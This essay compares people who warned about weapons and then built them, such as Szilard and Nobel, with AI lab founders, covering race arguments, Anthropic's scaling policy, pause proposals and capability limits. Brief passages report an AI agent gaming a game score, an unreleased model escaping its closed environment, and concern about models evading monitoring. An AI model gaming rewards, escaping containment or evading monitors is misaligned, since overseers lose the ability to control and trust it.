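# Peace and arms-control advocates who worked on the weapons they opposed, as analogies for AI safety advocates who build AI

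## People who warn of a weapon and then help to make it

Some of the people who did most to create a dangerous technology had earlier warned against it. The physicist Leo Szilard is the usual example for the atomic bomb, and several founders of the leading AI companies have done something similar. Writers on AI often compare these founders to Szilard, and sometimes add older cases, such as peace campaigners who backed a war once it had begun.

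Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a patent on it in 1934. He then persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. On 2 February 1939, a few weeks after news reached America that uranium nuclei could split, he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, a book on refugee scholars, that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction proved possible. He told Joliot that bombs that used a chain reaction would be dangerous in general and "particularly in the hands of certain governments".

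The letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed followed exactly six months later. In the text, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Einstein tells President Franklin Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs are conceivable and asks for watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action. Szilard wanted silence in February and an American programme in August because he feared Germany. From 1942 to 1946, Szilard was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

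Sam Altman went from warning about AI to building it within a year. Early in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference that June that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In December he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, which they would co-chair and whose stated aim was to benefit humanity. Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with a parable in which well-meaning elites send every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb, so that no country can monopolize the weapon.

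### Who fits the pattern

Szilard and Altman each warned about a technology before working on it.

Both parts of that definition need to be read loosely. Szilard gave his early warnings to colleagues and officials because he was trying to keep the idea quiet, whereas Altman published his. The "work" can also be something other than science. Most peace advocates in 1914 had opposed war itself rather than a particular weapon, and they then usually contributed votes, speeches or administrative service to the war effort.

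The fairness of the comparison also depends on whether someone opposes a technology or only warns about it. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, puts the chance of civilizational collapse at 10 to 25 percent. Yet he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that he does not believe anyone should shut the technology down. A charge of hypocrisy that applies to a pacifist who goes to work in a shell factory therefore does not automatically apply to Amodei, who by his own account has not reversed his position.

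On war he has moved further. In the broadcast version of the interview, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), the narrator describes him as a student with a reputation for anti-war advocacy, and Chang asks why his company was then among the first AI firms to sign up for classified American military networks. "The world changes", he replied, and pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the threat to Taiwan. (Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon by refusing to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.)

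Two other groups are often confused with these advocates. The first is inventors who repent only after the work is done. The usual example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* describes his years of moral struggle and his public concern about the hydrogen bomb and the arms race, but he had not campaigned against the atomic bomb before he built it. The nearest equivalent in AI is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Such regret may be sincere and useful, but it cannot explain why someone who already saw the danger would start the work.

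Other weapon makers never objected to what they built. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Nagamiya (2026) distinguishes the scientists who later felt deep remorse from those who kept arguing that nuclear weapons were indispensable to the balance of power. Edward Teller pressed for the hydrogen bomb for years and had not opposed it earlier.

One person can change roles over a lifetime. Szilard warned of the bomb, then helped to build it, and by the summer of 1945 was petitioning against its use on Japanese cities.

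### Peace societies, disarmament and arms control

Organised opposition to war is much older than the atomic bomb. The first peace societies appeared in New York in 1815 and in London in 1816. By 1900 the movement included religious pacifists, liberal lawyers, members of parliament and the socialist parties of Europe, who agreed on little. Some refused all fighting. Others favoured arbitration, in which two governments submit a dispute to neutral judges and promise to accept the verdict. The socialists hoped that workers would refuse to fight one another.

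The movement's greatest public events were two conferences at The Hague. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first, in 1899, to halt the growth of armaments. Delegates from 26 governments could not agree on any general limit, but they created a Permanent Court of Arbitration, which states could use if they chose, and banned a few weapons, including shells that spread poison gas. At the second conference, in 1907, delegates from 44 governments wrote longer rules for war on land and at sea, but on armaments they only resolved that governments should study the question. They recommended a third conference, which people expected around 1915, but by then the governments concerned were at war and several were using gas.

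These efforts gave rise to the terms "disarmament" and "arms control", which people often confuse. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons and the means to make them, as when a treaty requires both sides to scrap every missile. Arms control means limiting weapons that both sides keep, in the hope of making war less likely. A treaty that caps each side's missiles at a thousand is an example.

Whether a given person betrayed the cause can depend on whether the cause is arms control or disarmament. Someone who designs a safer or less provocative missile may be serving arms control faithfully, but a believer in disarmament may consider them a deserter. Physicists still argue about this. Zia Mian, of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, said in a 2019 talk that arms control has inherent contradictions as a way to end the threat of nuclear war, and he recommended that scientists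 learn from Szilard's later organizing.

### Fission and the Manhattan Project

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first chemical evidence of it in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what the evidence meant. According to Nagamiya, one fission releases about 200 million electron volts, nearly a hundred million times what a molecule of burning paper gives off, and frees two or three new neutrons, about 2.5 on average.

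Szilard had been waiting for those neutrons since 1933. If each one split another nucleus, a single fission would start a chain reaction, leading to 2.5 more fissions, then about 6, then about 16, and after ten rounds nearly 10,000. But many neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so the reaction keeps going only if at least one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another. A reactor holds that average at one, while in a bomb it stays well above one for about a millionth of a second. Both depend on the same physics, so nobody in 1939 could pursue the power source without also learning about the weapon.

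The obstacle to building a bomb was industrial. Uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most readily, makes up only about 0.7 percent of the natural metal. A bomb needed either nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element produced in reactors. Making either one required factories so large that only a government could pay for them.

The United States government funded the bomb through the Manhattan Project, which began in August 1942 and which General Leslie Groves commanded from that September. On 2 December, Enrico Fermi's group at Chicago, with Szilard's help, achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a stack of about 42 tons of uranium and 330 tons of graphite. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Many of the scientists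 were refugees from the Nazis. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Frontier labs and their favourite book

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its engineers first train a very large network to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. At OpenAI, Amodei and his colleagues found that models improved predictably as they added data and computing power, a discovery that made the work expensive. Amodei told Chang that models cost so much to create that a lab has to be a company with a business model. The lab therefore sells its models to businesses and the public, and uses the income, along with investment, to build larger ones.

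The same companies employ many people who study how to make AI safe, and the two kinds of work are hard to keep apart. For example, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software (Amodei mentions 271 in the Firefox browser). Amodei said that this hurt Anthropic commercially, but also that the model had sped up research inside the company, including work on its successors. Holding a model back from the public can therefore reduce misuse without slowing development.

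People in these companies have thought a lot about the atomic precedent, and many of them learned about it from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Cory Weinberg of The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in August 2026 that the book had become essential reading at Anthropic, whose employee book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak in late 2025. Amodei counts it among his favourites. When Chang asked whether he saw himself in Oppenheimer, he said that he identified most with Szilard and regarded Oppenheimer as "a failure case", since powerful technology needs checks and balances more than larger-than-life figures. His sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, told Stanford GSB (2026) that her favourite book is Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which is about the opening of the First World War.

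The fashion for the book extends beyond one company. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a review on the forum LessWrong, dates it to the past couple of years, and especially to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI. Readers take different things from the book. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, by an AI governance worker, rates the last few chapters, where scientists and officials begin to face what the weapon means for world politics, above the science and engineering that appeal to developers. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) looked through the book for the physicists' reasons to keep going. He found several that he also hears from AI developers, including the belief that someone will build the technology anyway and a failure to believe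 that the disaster could really happen.

Rhodes is calmer than his readers. He told Weinberg that every new technology, including coal and the car, has brought a moral panic, and that societies slowly develop legal and cultural controls on each one.

In Washington, comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project are usually about the technology and the race to build it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison ubiquitous and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. She thinks parts of it are misleading, and repeats other experts' point that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a model. That objection matters less when comparing people, because Szilard and Altman may have faced similar choices even if a bomb and a chatbot have little in common.

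### What the older cases can answer

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who wrote up the bomb's history for readers concerned with AI, suggests treating that history as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map, because the making of such a technology depends partly on chance and might go differently a second time. Read with that caution, the historical cases bear on three current disputes about AI labs.

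One question is why people joined. There are many letters and memoirs, but memoirs are written with hindsight, and a letter written at the time, like Szilard's to Joliot, is better evidence than anything he said twenty years later. The motives also vary more than the atomic case alone would suggest. They include loyalty to a country at war, fear of a rival's weapon, and the hope of restraining a project from inside.

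Another question is whether joining changed the outcome. Answering it means judging what would have happened had the person acted differently, and Szilard's own case is harder to judge than it looks. The immediate result of the letter to Roosevelt was a committee and $6,000 for uranium and graphite. According to Nagamiya, British reports that reached Washington in July 1941 had a profound effect on American thinking. Those reports grew out of a memorandum that Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Birmingham, so perhaps the United States would have built the bomb without Szilard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a 72-page study of the case by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that she set out to check whether Szilard had foreseen the danger and successfully reduced it.

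The last is what happened to the movement these people came from. A movement whose leading members go to work for the other side may gain expertise and a hearing, or it may lose its independence. This loss is usually called co-optation, and it happens when an institution absorbs its critics and their criticism weakens. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, has reason to care which happens, because it has close ties to the labs. In 2016 Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a group house with Holden Karnofsky, now Daniela's husband, who was then building up Open Philanthropy, later one of the community's largest funders. Dario, still a biologist by trade, was advising it on which research to support.

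## How people who warned about AI came to build it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Grace's study of Szilard, began as a project to build the kind of machine it now warns against. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught writer of twenty, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He expected that a program able to rewrite itself would soon surpass human intelligence. He wanted this to happen as early as possible because he assumed that such an intelligent machine would also work out what was right. Within a few years he had dropped that assumption and argued that a machine could be brilliant at reaching its goals even if those goals took no account of people. The institute stopped trying to write a self-improving program and began working on the theory of how to make one safe.

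Its conferences still helped people who were building AI. Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010. Hassabis founded DeepMind in London that year with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel became an early backer. Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

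DeepMind's founders said they were building AI for its benefits. Hassabis often said the company would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. For safety, the founders relied on the terms of the company's 2014 sale to Google, asking for an ethics board and a ban on military use. Google later adopted a general pledge not to develop AI for weapons, then removed it in February 2025. The post explaining the change, which Hassabis co-signed, cited global competition for leadership in AI.

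Google's purchase worried Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and who in 2014 called AI probably our biggest existential threat. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to him that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first, so Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". (The email came out years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.)

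This is the race argument, that one must build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise have it first. Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build the atomic bomb first, and Altman feared that Google would build human-level AI first, though Google's AI researchers included Legg, who shared Altman's fears about AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit the danger that a race would leave no time for precautions. It promised that if a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019, OpenAI accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

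### Leaving one lab to start another

Jack Clark, a technology journalist, joined OpenAI soon after it opened and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls a boat-racing video game that he and Dario Amodei wrote about in December 2016. OpenAI had trained a program to get a high score in the game. The program drove its boat in circles through the same barrel of points, hitting walls and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Amodei said he loved the boat because it explained the safety problem. The score rewarded something the trainers had not wanted. When the first GPT language models appeared, he and Clark walked around the office feeling that they could see what was coming, and were "a little frightened".

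Amodei responded by trying to move faster. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Amodei pressed OpenAI to train a model on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for smaller steps. According to Hao, he thought a long lead would give the company time to make its model safe before releasing it. The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to customers in June 2020.

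Amodei, Clark and several others then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* that they felt OpenAI had gone astray. The company argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that people with its worries should train large models because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers could not study those problems without such systems. This is one version of the inside-influence argument, which holds that people can restrain a dangerous technology better by working on it than by staying out.

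Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. At its launch in July, he said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He planned to make AI safe by making it as curious as possible. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2000 and later gave up.

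Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in July 2023 that superintelligence could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction, and started a team to work out how to control it. In November he and other board members dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The three promised to sell nothing until they had a safe superintelligence, so that customers and product launches could not hurry them. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

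OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google, and people who distrusted OpenAI later started three more companies. Each group of founders could say, perhaps rightly, that it was more careful than the people it had left, but each new company also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to start a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn whole jobs by trial and error. They said they aimed to fully automate the economy as soon as possible.

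Many people in the AI safety community saw this as a betrayal. Epoch had grants from Open Philanthropy and had looked for donors and staff among effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement supplies much of the community's money and people. A donor who paid for forecasts in order to reduce the danger from AI had some reason to feel misled when the forecasters left to speed up its development.

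But the three were probably never safety advocates. Their defenders answered that Epoch's job was to find out what was happening in AI, and that the founders, especially Barnett, had long disputed the usual arguments about AI risk in public. Besiroglu and Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they did not expect AI to do everything a remote worker can until about 2040 to 2045. Someone who believes that and thinks the risk is overrated will see automation mainly as a way to make people richer sooner.

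Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at Epoch but sympathised. He wrote that he had co-founded the group to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He also admitted to a selfish reason for wanting growth soon, which was that a ten-year delay might make a big difference to some of his older relatives.

On this evidence, the founders of Mechanize studied the danger closely and were not persuaded, so they are poor analogues for Szilard. Their donors fit the comparison better, because they paid for expertise that ended up being used to make AI systems more capable.

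### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it was racing was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to give real help in making biological weapons, the company had to have matching safeguards in place or pause development and deployment.

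Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy, and to a fair extent they did. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such documents. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks.

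On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy without the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic cited inconclusive evidence about risk as well as competition. Its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials did not clearly show that it was high, and by the time a trial ended there was a stronger model to test. The US government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models were probably beyond any one company, and the research organisation RAND had judged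 the highest level of security against theft by foreign states "currently not possible".

The old promise had also been weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, describe how its escape clause became broader. The first version let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement would trigger very costly measures or a pause.

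Anthropic replaced the promise with a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it because they think an honest policy is better than one the company would not follow. But they point out that stopping work would have sent a credible signal of danger, and that reporting an unacceptable risk while carrying on will not have the same effect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits the company with honesty but concludes that it is basically giving up on hard commitments.

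Holden Karnofsky, the funder whom Amodei once advised, led the work on the new version. His role complicates the argument for influencing a company from inside, because the people who wanted restraint were running the policy and rivals had copied much of it, yet the company still decided that it could not stop alone.

Anthropic did hold to a narrower limit that same week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, with what it described as similar limits. The refusal shows that a lab can turn down work even when doing so harms it, but also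 that the customer can quickly find another supplier.

### Asking for a way to slow down

On 4 June 2026, after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark. It reports that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May. Favaro and Clark write that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They think it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and they expect that Anthropic would use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

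Most of the difficulty is in verifying a pause. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its ingredients have many ordinary uses, and that whoever cheats during a pause could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends a pause. They concede that one lab could stop immediately on its own, but they think this would change little besides who was in front.

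IGP, the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, replied that the real obstacle is getting rival states to want to join, not methods of verification, and that they are unlikely to join if it means showing each other their most advanced systems. Others questioned the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock offering only days before. The offering went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The June statement may still have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence of restraint than the old promise would have been, had Anthropic kept it, because a pause that binds everyone sets the leading company back much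 less than one it takes alone.

AI company employees also asked the American government, in a statement published on 28 July, to help build the tools for slowing AI, should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list from that day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the total and OpenAI 330.

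OpenAI then slowed down on its own, at least for a time. It paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in September Altman backed "pacing" across the industry and accepted that it would have downsides.

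Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly".

In the autumn both companies let outside evaluators in to check on them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, now had much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

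In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then argued for common limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

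OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the scale for the limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten. Engineers call the logarithm of this number the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's own figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

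Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he found three faults in this one. First, it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a lab could make its loss look worse without making the model less able. Third, a cap on the first stage would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce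 models that depart from what people intend. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

This was a practical argument between rivals about how to write an arms-control agreement, with real data on both sides, but it had not yet committed either of them to anything.

### Whether the worried started the race

Critics say that safety money and talent did much to create the danger. henryaj points out that people who were worried about AI co-invented the training method that turned raw language models into usable assistants. They also worked out the scaling laws, which made gains predictable enough that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model became reasonable. Kaplan, Amodei and others published these laws in January 2020. At the comparable moment, Szilard was asking Joliot to publish nothing,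 and henryaj suggests that the AI researchers should have tried withholding their results first. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

The founders answer that AI was coming anyway. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". They have a point about the technology AI required. Google's researchers, not OpenAI's, invented the transformer, the design that all these language models use, and computing power was getting cheaper every year.

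Hao's reporting, though, is evidence that the race didn't have to start as early as it did. After GPT-3 appeared, the head of Google's AI research urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Chinese firms and investors also held back large sums until ChatGPT. If she is right, the people who worried most about AI probably brought the race forward by a few years. Whether a later start would have mattered depends on what people would have done with the extra time, and few governments were paying attention to the danger before ChatGPT.

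The founders also claim that a leading lab can do safety research that outsiders cannot. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best that the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A university could afford $18,000, but it would need a lab's consent to study an unreleased model. METR's six evaluators now have close to an employee's access at Anthropic without having joined the company.

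## Arms makers who said they worked for peace, before 1914

Most founders of AI companies say they are building something dangerous and can make it safer. Some nineteenth-century arms makers thought the danger itself would do good, because nobody would start a war if weapons were terrible enough. Others said they only made armour, which protects people. Either argument let a man work for peace and stay in the arms business, so it is hard to tell how sincere he was. But the arguments can be checked against what happened.

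### Gatling's two arguments

Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked gun with revolving barrels in November 1862, during the American Civil War. In an 1877 letter quoted by HistoryNet, he explained that he had watched troops leave Indianapolis and come back wounded, sick or dead, and that most of the dead had died of disease. He thought that if one man with a machine could do "as much battle duty as a hundred", armies could be much smaller and fewer men would face battle and disease.

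This reasoning is incomplete because a government whose soldiers have each become as effective as a hundred can either send a smaller army or send the same army and kill more people. European governments kept enlarging their armies until 1914.

Gatling's sales literature of 1863 argued instead that no troops would stand up to his gun, because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". That could be true only while the enemy had no such gun, and Gatling sold his to almost anyone. HistoryNet's list of his customers includes Russia and Turkey, which fought each other in 1877, and China and Japan, which did so in 1894.

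Conquest was easier where one side remained better armed. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* describes an 1879 battle in which a single British Gatling killed 473 Zulus within minutes. HistoryNet reports that late in life Gatling sometimes regretted inventing the gun, after seeing that it did not deter war.

There is little evidence that Gatling built the gun out of pity. His letter dates from twelve years after the Civil War, when he was still selling guns. In August of that year, after a summer of strikes and riots, his company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad and suggested that he arm himself against the next ones. The blog post *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reproduces the company's letter and takes its title from it. According to House Divided's *Richard Jordan Gatling (American National Biography)*, the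 idea for the gun may have come from an army colonel who thought the Union would need such a weapon. Writers disagree about Gatling's loyalties. HistoryNet says he opposed slavery and offered the gun only to the Union, but American Heritage says he was willing to sell it to the Confederacy too.

### Nobel and Suttner

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, hoped to prevent war with a weapon that would destroy both sides. In 1876 he hired Bertha Kinsky, an Austrian countess, as a secretary to run his house in Paris, but she left after about a week to marry Arthur von Suttner. As she remembered it, Nobel told her that he wished he could make a substance or machine of "such frightful efficacy for wholesale devastation" that wars would become impossible.

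The blogger dynomight, in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, presents this as Nobel's reply to Bertha von Suttner's worries about dynamite. Her own recollections make that unlikely. A year later, when Russia attacked Turkey, she and her husband sided with the Russians, and she had no objection to war in general. She took up the cause of peace in the 1880s. Her novel *Die Waffen nieder* (Lay Down Your Arms), about a woman who suffers through the wars of the age, came out in 1889. It made her an active leader of the peace movement, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's biography, *Bertha von Suttner*.

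By then Nobel had become a military inventor. Engineers mostly used dynamite to blast tunnels, canals and mines, but in 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, a powerful gunpowder that gave off almost no smoke, so that soldiers could see what they were shooting at. Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, says that it revolutionised military explosives. (He is a descendant of Alfred's brother Ludvig and writes with sympathy.)

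In 1891 Suttner asked Nobel for money. He sent some, with a letter complaining that the movement needed a programme more than money, and that anyone who called for disarmament came close to looking ridiculous. In August 1892 he attended her peace congress in Bern but hardly took part. Afterwards the Suttners joined him in Zurich, where he took them out on the lake. When he remarked that silk had paid for the villas on the shore, she said that dynamite factories were perhaps more profitable than silk mills, and less innocent. He answered that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He thought that once two army corps could destroy each other in a second, civilised nations would recoil in horror and disband their troops.

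Alfred Nobel told Bertha von Suttner that if she could convince him, he would do something great for the peace movement. In January 1893 he wrote to her that he wanted to found a peace prize, to be given every five years and only six times. He thought that if nations had not reformed within thirty years, they would fall back into barbarism. The First World War began twenty-one years after the letter. Nobel's own plan for preventing war was for all states to agree to take action against whichever of them attacked first.

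Early in 1894, Nobel bought Bofors, a Swedish ironworks that had started making guns. Beckmann's *Nobel’s long-distance correspondence led to gunpowder startup in Karlskoga* follows the purchase through Nobel's letters to his assistant, Ragnar Sohlman. Nobel had been testing guns outside Paris until the French authorities made it too difficult, and conditions at his next home, in San Remo, were poor. At Bofors he had a proper firing range and a gun workshop. He sent instructions by post, and Sohlman and his colleagues carried out the experiments. They hardened armour plate, shaped gun barrels by firing projectiles through them, and worked on a shell that would pierce a ship's side and explode only when well inside. Early in 1895, pleased with the shell, Nobel wrote that it would be great to see "old Sweden rivalling arms producers like Germany and England".

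Nobel signed his last will that November. It gave a fifth of the yearly income from his fortune to whoever had done most for fraternity between nations, for abolishing or reducing standing armies, and for holding peace congresses. He had teased Suttner about much the same things. Global Governance Forum's *Bertha von Suttner* quotes her Nobel lecture of 1906, in which she took the will as proof that he had gradually come to think the movement's goals attainable. She may have been right, though she had reasons to want it to be true. He kept working on guns, whether or not he had changed his mind about congresses.

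### The obituary that nobody has found

Little evidence supports the popular story that Alfred Nobel founded his prizes out of shame after reading his own obituary. In the story, a French newspaper confused him with his brother Ludvig, who died in 1888, and announced that "the merchant of death" was dead. *Between Research and Responsibility* (Sachs 2024) traces the story to a 1959 biography and reports that nobody has found the original article. *Le Figaro* did print a mistaken notice, which said that a man who could not easily pass for a benefactor of humanity had died at Cannes, but Nobel was used to such rudeness from the French press. Peter Nobel also finds no evidence that a bad conscience lay behind the prizes.

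Nobel was neither secretive nor a pacifist in the usual sense, despite a related legend that he was a secret pacifist. Peter Nobel does call him a pacifist, but the word usually means someone who refuses to support any war, and Nobel wanted governments to fight aggressors together and thought that a country needed its own arms industry. He also told Suttner what he thought of her congresses and told Sohlman what he hoped for from Bofors. In remarks that dynomight quotes without giving a source, he called his munitions "rather fiendish" but very interesting as theoretical problems. That interest probably explains his involvement in Bofors better than any plan for peace does, since frightening nations into disarming didn't particularly require Sweden to compete with German and English arms makers.

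### How 1914 tested the argument

Nobel's argument works only if both governments know how destructive a war would be, each expects to suffer that destruction itself, and their leaders can stop a quarrel before it becomes a war.

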